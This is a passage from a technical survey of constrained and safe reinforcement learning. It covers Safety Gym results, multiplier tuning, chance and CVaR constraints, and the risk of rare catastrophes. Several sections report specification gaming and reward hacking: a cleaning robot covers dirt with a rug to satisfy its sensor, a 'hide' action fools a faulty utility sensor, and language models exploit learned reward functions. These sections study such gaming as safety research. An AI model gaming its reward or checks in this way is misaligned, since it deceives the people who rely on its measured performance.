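In the first episode, the agent knows nothing about other policies, so u = 0. With b = 6 and ξ = 1, ψ is 6/7. The agent therefore has a one-in-seven chance of spending its first episode choosing actions uniformly at random. In the fast/careful example, this random policy has a utility of 5, which is below the floor, but the theorem's executed policy includes the coin toss and meets the floor. The algorithms of Liu, Zhou and colleagues and of Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues begin with the safe policy alone. For a machine that can hurt someone in its first episode, this difference matters more than how fast regret falls.

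### When the margin or the safe policy is unknown

The agent may know a safe policy without knowing its margin. Li and colleagues then run that policy repeatedly until the data prove a margin. With one floor on episodes of H steps, this takes at most

1 + 8H² ln(4T/δ)/ξ²

episodes with high probability. For H = 10, a million training episodes and δ = 0.05, that is about 910 episodes if the margin is 4 and about 58,000 if it is 0.5. All of these episodes are safe, because the policy is.

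An agent that knows only that a safe policy exists cannot guarantee zero violation in general, as the button example shows. At best, its total violation stops growing. Liu and colleagues (2021) achieve this with a primal-dual method that tightens the floor by an amount shrinking roughly as 1/√k, where k is the episode number. The early tightening makes λ rise faster and builds up surpluses that offset earlier shortfalls. They use the weak measure of total violation, so these surpluses count in full against the shortfalls.

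The limit does not depend on the number of episodes, but it can be very large. Its leading term is of order H⁵S³A/ξ², where ξ is now the margin the agent knows is possible. With H = 10, S = 10, A = 2 and ξ = 4, this is 12.5 million before constants and logarithms. No episode can miss the floor by more than 10, so the bound would allow more than a million episodes with the largest possible shortfall.

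The 2026 multi-objective paper improves on this. Its algorithm starts with a search phase, in which the agent ignores reward and looks for a safe policy. One procedure picks policies to reduce cost, while another puts weight on whichever constraint is least well satisfied. The phase ends when the accumulated surplus is too large to be due to chance, and a mixture of the policies tried so far becomes the safe policy. Every later episode meets the floor, in the sense that includes the coin toss. The total violation is therefore at most H times the length of the search phase, which is a strong bound, with no cancellation. For the same numbers, the search phase is of order H⁴S²A/ξ², or 125,000 episodes, and the total violation is at most of order 1.25 million. The agent still has to behave unsafely to learn what is safe, but only in a single block at the start, which engineers can plan for.

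### Simulators and machines among people

In a simulator, a violation during training harms nobody and only the deployed policy matters. Relaxed or strict feasibility is therefore the right requirement, and a low weak violation is useful only as a step towards it. If the reward and the floor are rough estimates, relaxed feasibility is usually enough, and the extra data needed for strict feasibility may be better used to make the simulator accurate. If the floor is a legal limit, a tightened floor is the sensible choice. In either case, a single returned policy is better than a mixture when only one machine will use it.

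A machine that learns among people needs episode-wise safety, because a careful episode does not undo an earlier accident. The weak measure lets the two cancel, which makes it a poor measure of injuries. It suits quantities that can be pooled over time, such as a battery's energy or the average power of a wireless sensor network, an application that both Vaswani and colleagues and Bai and colleagues mention. If designers can't achieve episode-wise safety, the strong violation at least counts every shortfall.

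A known safe policy is often available in practice. For a self-driving car, Li and colleagues suggest a cautious rule-based controller with strict speed limits and priority for avoiding collisions. Where no such controller is available, designers can train a policy in a simulator with a tightened floor, then run it on the real machine until they have enough data to certify a margin. The theorems do not cover those first real runs, since a policy that is safe in the simulator may not be safe on the road, so the runs need a human supervisor or a physical safeguard. Once the margin is certified, the machine can continue learning under an episode-wise method.

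## The case for stating safety as a constraint

The guarantees in the previous sections assume that the designer has written safety as a floor or a cost budget. A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty for unsafe behaviour from the reward and use ordinary reinforcement learning. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, argued against this and proposed constraints as the standard way to state safety requirements.

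### The argument

Ray and colleagues, then at OpenAI, hold that designers should specify safety separately from performance, and that constraints are the natural form for the safety part. Their case has four premises:

1. Safety engineers reduce harm by keeping a system away from hazards, so they already state requirements as limits to respect.
2. No map from a desired safety level to a penalty weight can be checked before training. If the weight is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.
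3. Even a fixed weight that produces a safe final policy does not ensure safe behaviour while the agent is learning.
4. Safety saturates. Beyond some level, a lower cost no longer makes the system usefully safer. A budget marks that level, and a weighted sum of objectives has no standard equivalent.

The argument does not favour any particular algorithm. It also covers more than limits on expected total cost, because Ray and colleagues' definition of constrained reinforcement learning includes limits on the probability of a high cost and limits that apply in every state. But their experiments use a budget on the expected total.

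### Safety Gym and its 2019 results

The same paper introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with separate scores for reward and cost. The three robots are a simple one that moves on a plane, a wheeled car and a four-legged walker. Each robot has three tasks, which are to reach goals, press the right buttons and push a box to a goal. Each task comes at two levels of clutter, which makes 18 constrained tasks in total. The hazards include fragile vases and moving objects, and their layout changes in every episode so that an agent cannot memorise a route.

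The cost is 1 at each step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and the cost budget was 25, so an agent could behave unsafely in up to 2.5% of its steps on average. The equivalent floor is an expected 975 safe steps per episode.

The experiments compared two standard unconstrained algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with versions of both that learn a Lagrange multiplier and with constrained policy optimisation. Each algorithm ran with three random seeds per task, for 10 million steps (100 million for the walker). The table shows each result divided by that of unconstrained PPO. "Violation" is the cost above the budget at the end of training, while "cost rate" counts every unsafe step during training.

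| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate | Return on the walker's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PPO with learned multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 | 0.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 | 0.688 |
| TRPO with learned multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 | 0.054 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 | 0.552 |

PPO with a learned multiplier removed 97% of the excess cost but kept an average of only 24% of the return. The simple robot and the car kept 35% and 37%, while the walker kept none, although it had learned to walk well without a constraint.

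Constrained policy optimisation kept much more of the return but still had 59% of the excess cost. This contradicted the results that Joshua Achiam and colleagues published for the method in 2017. Ray and colleagues, who include Achiam, attribute the failure to approximation errors on harder tasks. They rank every agent that breaks the constraint below every agent that meets it, so the higher return does not count in the method's favour.

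These numbers are dated, and they came from hand-tuned settings that Ray and colleagues warned against treating as each method's best. The results show that a learned multiplier can bring costs down close to a budget. But no agent in the comparison trained with a fixed penalty, so the main dispute, whether a well-chosen penalty would have done worse, remains open.

Later benchmarks widened the range of tasks. Safety-Gymnasium, which most of the recent studies below use, added more robots and algorithms. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), another successor, has seven movement tasks, eight kinds of constraint, and robots that include drones and arms. Its algorithms all share the same basic learner, which makes it easier to see differences in how they handle safety. Zhao and colleagues note that TRPO with a learned multiplier has no theoretical guarantee of meeting the constraint, and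 the convergence theorems described earlier do not automatically carry over to it.

### Requirements as limits

The first premise describes many requirements well. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, give the example of a heating system. It is easier to require a comfortable temperature and minimise energy use than to decide how many units of energy a degree of comfort is worth.

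But the first premise gives a reason to set limits, not a reason to write them as expected totals. Many engineering limits, such as the maximum torque for a robot's joint, apply to every machine at every moment. A budget on an expected total is much weaker, and an engineer who wants a robot to stay away from fragile objects would hardly accept 25 unsafe steps per episode.

Ray and colleagues also argue from the reward hypothesis that cost functions can express a vast range of constraints. Relying on the hypothesis weakens their case for separate constraints, because if a single reward could express every goal, as the hypothesis holds, a separate constraint would be convenient but never necessary.

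### Choosing a weight before training

The fast/careful agent illustrates the second premise. Its optimal multiplier is 0.6 for every floor strictly between 0 and 10, so a designer who knows the correct weight cannot infer the intended floor from it. In larger problems, the designer also has to search for the weight.

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured how this search grows with the number of requirements. Their agent had to reach a goal in a simulated arena. It also had to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off forbidden terrain (lava) 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. For each requirement they tried seven penalty weights, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and they trained a separate agent for every combination:

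- With the first requirement alone, all 7 agents met it and many also did well at the main task.
- With the first two, only 2 of 49 agents met both and did well.
- With all three, none of the 343 agents did.

A grid with seven values per weight is coarse, so a better search might have found suitable weights where this one found none. But each new requirement multiplies the number of runs in such a grid by seven, and here the number of good policies also fell.

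Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, made the comparison that was missing in 2019. They trained agents on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks with 25 fixed weights, using ten seeds for each and 10 million steps per run, for a total of about 1,000 runs. They then picked the weight at which the final cost met a budget of 25 and compared that weight with a multiplier adjusted by gradient steps during training.

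The best weight differed between tasks, and the return fell when the weight was higher. The learned multiplier matched the best fixed weight on two tasks and earned a higher return on the other two, without a search for the right weight. This is good evidence for the second premise, though all four tasks involve similar navigation and collision avoidance. The researchers also did not put rewards on a common scale. Doubling every reward doubles the weight needed, so some of the variation in the best weight may come from differences in reward scale.

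*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) also reports that small fixed penalty weights of 0.1 and 0.2 led to large violations of temperature limits, while the agent with a learned multiplier had the lowest violation rate of the agents compared. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives an example from outside reinforcement learning, in which at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero. Finding a suitable penalty weight took seven full training runs, whereas a constrained method can solve the same problem in one.

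### The tuning that remains

A learned multiplier has its own settings to tune. According to *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the widely used toolkit OmniSafe, Lagrangian algorithms are sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and learning rate. If either is too large, the agent may earn little reward, and otherwise it may violate the constraint.

Ramirez and colleagues report a more encouraging result. In a classification task where the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%, the learned multiplier met the target for step sizes spanning orders of magnitude, while no fixed weight on the same grid of values did. But that task had a fixed data set, whereas a reinforcement learning agent changes its own data whenever it changes its behaviour. I therefore expect the toolkit's warning to be the better guide for robots.

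A method that adjusts the multiplier automatically can still require a search over fixed penalty weights. The method in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) needs an upper limit for the multiplier. To set it, the researchers tested eight fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 in each of five environments and chose the largest weight up to which the agent kept more than 75% of its unpenalised return. The limits ranged from 1 to 30, and the multiplier's step size was equal to the limit.

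The designer must also choose the budget, which Ray and colleagues describe as a setting for a human to select. But a budget is in the same units as the cost, so the designer can compare it with the measured result, whereas a weight of 3 has no meaning until someone has trained an agent with it. The second premise therefore holds, though constraints only reduce the tuning.

### Requirements as frequencies

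Roy and colleagues make budgets easier to choose by restricting each cost function to 1 when a particular behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The expected total then corresponds to a share of discounted time. When γ = 0.9, the maximum total is 10, so "look at the marker 90% of the time" becomes a floor of 9. The designer can specify the frequency directly. With arbitrary cost functions, researchers had sometimes trained an unconstrained agent first to find the typical range of costs.

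Roy and colleagues made two changes to the learning method to handle several requirements at once. A behaviour that takes a long time to discover can drive its multiplier so high that learning becomes unstable, so they first scaled the multipliers and the weight on the main reward to add up to 1. The second change addresses a problem this scaling creates. While the agent is violating several requirements, their multipliers take up nearly all the weight, so the agent learns little about the main task.

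The remedy is to make success at the main task a requirement too, with its own multiplier. Roy and colleagues explain in their conference slides that this multiplier weights the main reward until the agent meets the other requirements.

The intended use was designing video game characters, whose behaviour can naturally be specified by frequencies. A character that steps into lava in 1% of its moves harms nobody, and a designer may even want occasional lapses. Constraints make it easy to state a frequency, which helps when specifying behaviour in general, but for a dangerous behaviour the acceptable frequency may be the hardest number to choose.

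### Behaviour during training

The third premise matters when training itself can do harm. Ray and colleagues expected agents to train increasingly in the real world, because simulators would not capture complex systems or interactions with people. They say that constraints solve the problem if the agent also satisfies them while exploring. That condition is essential, because setting a budget does not ensure that a learning agent stays within it.

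In practice, learned multipliers often handle safety constraints badly. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found that oscillations in the multipliers lead to violations during training. The paper's remedy, PID control, also makes the multiplier respond to the current excess cost and to how fast the cost is rising.

Spoor and colleagues compared this remedy with the ordinary gradient update, using six seeds. The table gives each method's highest return within the budget, and the share of training steps that exceeded the budget after the agent first met it.

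| Task | Gradient: best return | Gradient: over budget | PID: best return | PID: over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99 | 44.7% | 47.82 | 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.76 | 47.3% | never met the budget | – |
| Button | 5.23 | 24.4% | 4.17 | 26.6% |
| Push | 3.04 | 20.8% | 3.63 | 2.2% |

PID control helped greatly on two tasks and failed on one. The test used one PID configuration for all tasks and omitted the term for rising cost, so better tuning might improve the results. But needing such tuning is a weakness, because the method is meant to avoid it.

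Agents with the best fixed weight behaved more cautiously during training than those with a learned multiplier. A learned multiplier starts near zero, so the agent first pursues reward and corrects itself later. On this evidence, the third premise does not favour learned multipliers over penalties. However, the comparison is biased towards the fixed weight because it excludes violations from the 250 training runs per task used to find that weight. Many of those runs used weights too low to keep the agent safe, and on real robots their violations would count too.

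Two 2026 papers address the multiplier's instability. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* treats unknown influences on the cost as a disturbance that a controller can estimate and cancel, and reports less oscillation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* trains a network that gives each state its own multiplier. It reports fewer violations during training than earlier multiplier methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

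Researchers also disagree about how to measure safety during training. Ray and colleagues recommend the cost rate, but Eckel and colleagues object that it ignores how violations cluster. They show two paths with similar total costs, one with eight unsafe steps in a row and the other with at most three in a row. The first agent stays inside the unsafe region, while the second probes its edge and learns where the boundary lies. They propose a measure based on the longest run of unsafe steps in each episode. They also built a small two-dimensional test with four levels of difficulty. On the two hardest, none of the five algorithms they tried settled safely in the corridor that contains the best permitted point.

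### Whether safety saturates

Some quantities do saturate. Once a room is comfortable, more heating is pointless, and a battery that reliably lasts the day need not last two. But each injury avoided matters as much as the one before, regardless of the budget.

The paper's evaluation method is hard to reconcile with the fourth premise. Ray and colleagues choose a measure that counts all costs during training, including those within the budget, because they argue that equal costs usually mean equal risk. If that is right, going from 25 unsafe steps to 5 removes 80% of the risk, and safety has not saturated at 25. The budget in Safety Gym is better understood as a level that researchers agreed to tolerate for comparison.

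A designer can combine a floor with a preference for more safety by adding a small weight on utility to the reward. Suppose the fast/careful agent has a floor of 6 and also receives 0.1 for each unit of utility. Each extra unit of utility reduces its original reward by 0.6, so it still stops at 6. In a problem where each extra unit reduced the original reward by less than 0.1, the agent would exceed the floor.

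### A level that others can check

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a stated limit makes developers more accountable. The finished system either meets the limit or does not, so other people can check, report and contest the claim that it does. They can also see when a developer relaxes the limit, whereas lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement too but looks like routine tuning.

Accountability seems a better reason for constraints than either saturation or behaviour during training, but it does not depend on the learning algorithm. It comes from publishing a limit and testing the result against it. A developer could do both with a penalty method, by searching for a penalty weight that meets the limit. A constrained method makes this easier because the limit is already part of the training problem.

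Ramirez and colleagues limit their claim to non-negotiable requirements and accept that penalties may suit softer preferences. They also concede that a model can meet a constraint on its training data but violate it on new data. A published limit therefore needs testing under the conditions where people will use the system.

### When the cost function is wrong

The main objection to this approach is that somebody still has to write the cost function. An error in it can make an agent unsafe, just as an error in the reward can. Constraints may therefore only move the problem of alignment, getting an agent to do what its users intend, to the cost function.

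A floor can fail completely in this way if a third action, "hide", is added to the fast/careful example. Hiding has a reward of 1 and a true utility of 0, which a faulty sensor records as 1. An agent that always hides has a recorded V_r of 10 and a recorded V_g of 10, so it appears to exceed the floor of 6, but its true V_g is 0. Raising the floor does not help, since the recorded utility is already at its maximum. The multiplier λ* is 0, so meeting the floor appears to require no loss of reward.

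Ray and colleagues reply that constraints are compatible with methods that learn from people, because human judgements that can train a reward function can also train a cost function. They also conjecture that separating what an agent should do from what it should not do makes safety requirements easier to learn and transfer between tasks. A reward for assembling one product may be useless for another, but a cost for violating "do not physically strike a human" applies to both.

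The point about compatibility is correct, but agents exploit errors in learned functions. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes language models whose text scores very high under a learned reward function but poorly with human raters. This evidence concerns rewards, but agents have the same incentive to exploit errors in a learned cost function. If the function assigns no cost to a harmful action, the agent can take that action to collect reward without using any of its cost budget.

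The conjecture about transfer is plausible for a prohibition as general as not hitting people. The 2019 paper does not test it and lists transfer between tasks and between safety requirements as future work. Even a sound prohibition may transfer badly if the learned version relies on the sensors or surroundings of the first task.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests what happens when the designer already knows the loopholes. A robot on a five-by-five grid should carry four pieces of dirt to a bin, but its reward comes from a sensor that counts cells that do not look dirty. The robot can therefore also earn reward by covering dirt with a rug, or by picking it up and never delivering it. After 500 episodes of training on this reward, the robot covered two pieces and delivered none.

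Osei then added a cost of 1 for each covered piece and for any piece still in the robot's grip at the end. With this cost, every gain on the sensor is either a true delivery or a recorded violation:

sensor gain = deliveries + cost.

A hard cap of K on the cost would therefore guarantee at least (sensor gain − K) deliveries in every episode. The experiment used a fixed penalty weight of 2 instead of a cap. The new robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces, but it ended the episode holding a third, so it was still using one of the two loopholes.

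The cost may not account for all of the improvement. The second robot trained for 800 episodes, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the program overwrote those demonstrations during training, and the robot's true performance fell back towards that of the first robot. The study also used only one layout. Above all, the guarantee depends on a complete list of loopholes. If the robot could also push dirt under a cupboard, the equation would no longer hold and the penalty would not discourage doing so.

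*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes agents that exploit a flawed reward from agents that exploit bugs or omissions in an environment whose reward is reasonable, although the boundary between the two categories is fuzzy. The usual remedy for omissions is to enforce constraints that the designers had left implicit. Constraints are thus a good way to close a gap, but only once someone has noticed it.

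Expert behaviour may reveal constraints that nobody has written down. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) infers them from what an expert avoids. In one of its test problems, a track has rewards on certain tiles, and an unconstrained agent earns more by stepping back and forth on one tile than the expert does by driving round as intended. The difference between the two is evidence of a missing rule. But expert behaviour does not show whether an action the expert never considered is forbidden or merely unfamiliar.

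The reply by Ray and colleagues therefore shows that constraints can work alongside methods for learning human intentions, but it leaves most of the objection unanswered. The objection also applies to fixed penalties, since they use the same cost function and fail on the same errors.

### Uses outside simulation

The best-documented practical success is much older than this debate. In *A Statewide Pavement Management System*, Golabi, Kulkarni and Way (1982) describe a system that chose maintenance policies for Arizona's 7,400 miles of highway. In its first year, 1980–81, it saved $14 million, almost a third of the state's road preservation budget. They forecast another $101 million in savings over the next four years.

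The system planned from a known model rather than learning by trial and error. According to *20/30 Hindsight*, a later account, a Markov process modelled how traffic and weather wore down the road surface and how much repairs improved it. A linear program then minimised the total cost of keeping the network at specified standards. Because road condition was a constraint, the engineers did not have to put a price on a cracked mile of road.

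Highways also suit expected totals unusually well. The optimal policy may randomise between repairs for roads in the same condition. Across thousands of miles, engineers can implement a probability of 0.3 by repairing 30% of them instead of randomising for each mile, although they still have to decide which miles to repair. The reported savings measure the value of planning the whole network together, so they do not show whether a constraint works better than a penalty.

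Alaska adopted a similar system, also based on a Markov decision process. Johnson, Connor and Kulkarni, in *Organizational Implementation and Application of Alaska's Pavement Management System*, describe committees of planners, designers and maintenance staff that supplied and reviewed its data. The committees used the model's recommendations to help define repair projects, so the optimal policy was not applied automatically.

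The robot results in this section, by contrast, come from policies learned in simulation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* leaves real robots and safety-critical systems to future work. The Arizona result is weak evidence for learned constraints, because Arizona's engineers had a model of their roads before they chose a policy, while a learning robot has to discover its hazards.

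In *Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) use learned multipliers for requirements such as energy budgets and message delivery in drone swarms. They leave collision avoidance in self-driving cars and power limits on emergency transmitters to deterministic mechanisms beneath the learning system because, they argue, penalty terms in an objective create a trade-off and cannot guarantee a limit that must hold at every instant.

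## What an expected-utility floor leaves unprotected

An expected total averages over all the runs a policy could produce, so a floor on it does not limit how bad a single run can be. This averaging is harmless for energy use but not for injuries, as with shortfalls during training.

### Two policies with the same expected utility

The fast/careful agent, with γ = 0.9 and a floor of 6, can meet its floor in different ways. A one-toss agent chooses once, at the start of the run, to be careful throughout (probability 0.6) or fast throughout (probability 0.4). A step-by-step agent chooses independently at every step, with the same probabilities. Both have the same occupancy measure, so both have V_g = 6 and V_r = 6.4, and both are optimal.

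Let G = Σ γᵗ g(sₜ, aₜ) be the total utility of a single run, so that V_g = E[G]. For the one-toss agent, G is 10 in 60% of runs and 0 in the other 40%, which gives a standard deviation of 4.9. The step-by-step agent's choices are independent, so their variances add:

Var(G) = 0.6 × 0.4 × (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = 0.24/0.19 ≈ 1.26.

Its standard deviation is therefore about 1.1, and only about 4% of its runs have a total below 4.

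An algorithm that solves the constrained problem may return either policy, and the mixture policies that many learning algorithms produce resemble the one-toss agent. Guarantees that hold "with high probability" do not help here because, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the probability refers to randomness in the learning process. The learner will probably execute only policies with an acceptable expected cost, but individual runs of those policies can still exceed the limit.

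### Rare catastrophes

*SteinGate* (2026) objects that a policy can meet an expected-cost limit by balancing rare catastrophic failures against many safe runs. Suppose a delivery vehicle has a cost budget of 1 per run, scratching a wall has a cost of 1, and hitting a person has a cost of K. A clumsy policy scratches one wall in every run but never hits anyone, while a reckless policy never scratches a wall but hits a person in one run out of 10,000. The expected cost per run is 1 for the clumsy policy and K/10,000 for the reckless one. If K = 1,000, the reckless policy's expected cost is 0.1, so by this measure it looks ten times safer.

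A larger K repairs this. Costs are never negative, so a budget of d requires K × Pr(hit) ≤ d, and therefore

Pr(hit) ≤ d/K.

With K equal to a million, the vehicle may hit someone in at most one run out of a million, so the designer can choose K from the acceptable probability of a hit. But the two kinds of damage still share one budget, and a vehicle that learns to avoid walls can use all of it on hitting people. A separate constraint on hitting people, with a cost of 1 for a hit and a budget of one millionth, prevents this.

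Neither version makes the probability easy to measure. If K is a million and a policy's true hit probability is one in a million, its expected cost is 1. A tester who watches 10,000 runs has a 99% chance of seeing no hit and estimating the cost as 0. With a single hit, the estimate is 100. The cost of one run has a standard deviation of 1,000, so reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes 100 million runs. Rescaling the cost to 1 and the budget to one millionth does not change the number of runs needed. Even showing with 95% confidence that the probability is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a hit.

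Learning suffers too. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, bound the constraint violation throughout training, provided that the agent performs enough runs before each update. One of the two conditions on that number is

N ≥ 2B² log(4/δ)/ε²,

where B is the largest value that the cost estimate from one run can take, ε is the permitted error and δ the permitted chance of failure. Raising the largest cost from 1 to a million multiplies this bound by 10¹². The bound is a worst case, but a milder form of the problem appeared in the experiments. When the constraint only recorded whether a whole run was safe, learning tended to stall, possibly because that signal is sparse. Mestres and colleagues instead charged a cost for every unsafe step and made the cost rise as the robot approached the edge of the safe region.

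*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses a similar device. The robot incurs a cost within a danger distance larger than the collision distance, so it learns from near misses, which are frequent enough to estimate. But limiting near misses doesn't set a definite limit on collisions unless the designer knows how often near misses lead to collisions.

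### Stricter requirements

Wachi, Shen and Sui compare seven forms of safety constraint in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Written for utility instead of cost, the main alternatives to a floor on V_g are:

- a chance constraint on the run's total: Pr(G ≥ d) ≥ 1 − δ;
- a limit on the total that holds with certainty: Pr(G ≥ d) = 1;
- a limit at every step: Pr(g(sₜ, aₜ) ≥ dₜ) = 1 for every t.

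Conditional value at risk, which the survey does not treat, is the average of G over the worst share α of runs. The corresponding constraint requires this average to be at least d. With α = 1 it is the ordinary floor, and as α shrinks towards 0 it approaches a requirement that G be at least d with certainty. The constraint implies the floor V_g ≥ d, because the average over all runs is at least the average over the worst share. It also ensures that at most a share α of runs fall below d, which is a chance constraint with δ = α.

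A chance constraint and a floor on V_g do not imply each other. If 95% of runs have a total of exactly 4 and the rest have 0, the agent meets a chance constraint with d = 4 and δ = 0.05, but V_g is only 3.8. In the other direction, let M = 1/(1−γ) be the largest possible total. Runs that reach d have a total of at most M, and the others have less than d, so V_g ≥ b implies

Pr(G ≥ d) ≥ (b − d)/(M − d).

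For b = 6, d = 4 and M = 10, this guarantees only that a third of runs reach 4, but for b = 9.9 it guarantees that 98% do. A floor close to the maximum therefore protects most runs, though it leaves a small Slater margin.

A chance constraint doesn't measure how bad the bad runs are, since totals of 3.9 and 0 both count as failures to reach 4. Conditional value at risk depends on the size of the shortfall.

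The fast/careful agent can guarantee a total of 6 by going fast whenever it could still reach 6 afterwards, and being careful otherwise. It then goes fast four times, is careful twice, goes fast once more, and is mostly careful after that. Its total is exactly 6 in every run. A run with total G earns a reward of 10 − 0.6G, so this budgeting agent also earns 6.4.

| Requirement | One toss | Toss at every step | Budgeting agent | Always careful |
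|---|---|---|---|---|
| V_g ≥ 6 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| G ≥ 4 in 95% of runs | no (60%) | yes (96%) | yes | yes |
| Worst tenth of runs averages at least 3.5 | no (0) | yes (about 4) | yes (6) | yes (10) |
| G ≥ 6 in every run | no | no | yes | yes |
| Careful at every step | no | no | no | yes |
| Expected reward | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 4 |

Guaranteeing the total does not lower the expected reward here, because the agent's own choices determine the total. The delivery robot's total also depends on chance, since the fast route breaks it with probability 1/4. To guarantee 4 discounted working steps, the robot must be careful for its first seven deliveries and can always go fast after that. Its expected reward is then about 2.10, compared with 2.2 when only the expected number of discounted working steps must reach 4.

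Papers use the term "conditional value at risk" for different things. The constraint in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* applies to values at individual steps, such as a robot's velocity, pooled over the policy's behaviour, so an agent could meet it even if all its worst steps fell in a few runs. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for the expected amount by which a run's cost exceeds its limit, averaged over all runs, not only the worst. A designer who takes a threshold from either paper needs to check which quantity it limits.

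### Rewriting a stricter requirement as a floor

The designer can express several of these requirements as expected totals by changing the cost function or enlarging the state. The methods described earlier then apply, but enlarging the state may make the problem far bigger.

**An indicator of harm.** A cost of 1 in every unsafe state and 0 elsewhere makes the expected total equal to the expected number of unsafe steps. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

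Pr(the run is ever unsafe) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps].

A budget of 0.01 on the right side therefore guarantees a probability of at most 1%, but it can be much stricter than intended. If a robot that enters the unsafe region stays there for 50 steps on average, the budget limits the probability of entering to 0.02%.

The inequality holds only when costs are undiscounted. With discounting, an accident late in the episode counts for less, so the guarantee is weaker. Mestres and colleagues prove a formula by which an intended limit of 5% guarantees only 8.6% in a 101-step episode with γ = 0.99.

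The conversion is exact if only the first violation in a run counts towards the constraint. A run can have only one first violation, so the probabilities of a first violation at each step add up to the probability of any violation. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) describes a binary variable that records whether the run has ever been unsafe, which at most doubles the number of states. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) uses the same idea. However, this constraint gives the agent no reason to avoid further violations after the first. Unless the episode ends there, the designer needs another constraint for what follows.

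A chance constraint on G requires the state to include the utility collected so far. The agent then receives 1 at the end of the run if the total has reached d, and the expected value of this number must be at least 1 − δ. This is difficult because the total can take many values, about a million after 20 steps for the fast/careful agent. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, track the remaining cost budget and round it to a grid, always in the direction that makes the agent look less safe. A grid from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.01 still has about 1,000 levels for every original state, and three constraints give about a billion combinations.

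Conditional value at risk needs the running total as well. The worst share α of runs averages at least d exactly when some number z satisfies

E[ [z − G]₊ ] ≤ α(z − d).

For a fixed z, this is a budget on an expected cost incurred at the end of the run. The designer must then search over z. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control with Static Risk Measures* (2026) likewise adds the accumulated cost to the state to handle risk measures of the total cost.

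**A remaining budget.** A limit on the total cost that holds with certainty turns into limits at each step. Let ξ be the total budget and let the remaining budget η start at ξ and change by

ηₜ₊₁ = (ηₜ − cₜ)/γ.

Dividing by γ expresses the budget in the units of the next step. Wachi and colleagues show that the total stays within ξ exactly when cₜ ≤ ηₜ at every step. The budgeting agent follows this rule, with a cost of 1 for going fast and ξ = 4. Its remaining budget falls from 4 to 3.33, 2.59, 1.77 and 0.86, which is too little for another fast step. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise uses the remaining budget and time to set a threshold for each action.

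The survey also turns the ordinary expected-cost budget into a limit on the expected cost of each step. These limits are the expected remaining budgets, which depend on the policy, so a designer cannot specify them before choosing a policy.

Fixed penalties become more effective once the state includes the accumulated cost. Jiang and colleagues deduct λ times the whole cost of any run that exceeds its limit c_max. Let R be the best reward without a constraint and R₀ the best reward when no run may exceed the limit. The agent could earn R₀ without any penalty, so its best policy cannot lose more than R − R₀ in expected penalties. Each violating run loses at least λc_max, and therefore

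Pr(violation) ≤ (R − R₀)/(λc_max).

With R = 10, R₀ = 6.4 and c_max = 4, a weight of 18 keeps the probability below 5%. Keeping it below one in a million takes a weight of 900,000, which brings back the problem of estimating the rare catastrophe. The weight guarantees only that the policy is feasible, and the policy may be more cautious than necessary.

### How hard the stricter problems are

*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) compares expectation, chance and almost-sure constraints, the last of which must hold with probability one. Each also has an "anytime" version, in which the limit applies to the running total at every step. Linear programming solves the problem with an expectation constraint in polynomial time if policies may be randomised, but every other type is NP-hard even then.

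The problem is hard because costs add up over a run. A ban on certain states is easier to handle, because the designer can remove every action that might lead to one, and repeat this until no such action remains. When the limit is on total cost, *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) shows that some optimal policy is deterministic but must track the accumulated cost. The paper solves the problem efficiently when the costs have few digits, which keeps the number of possible totals small.

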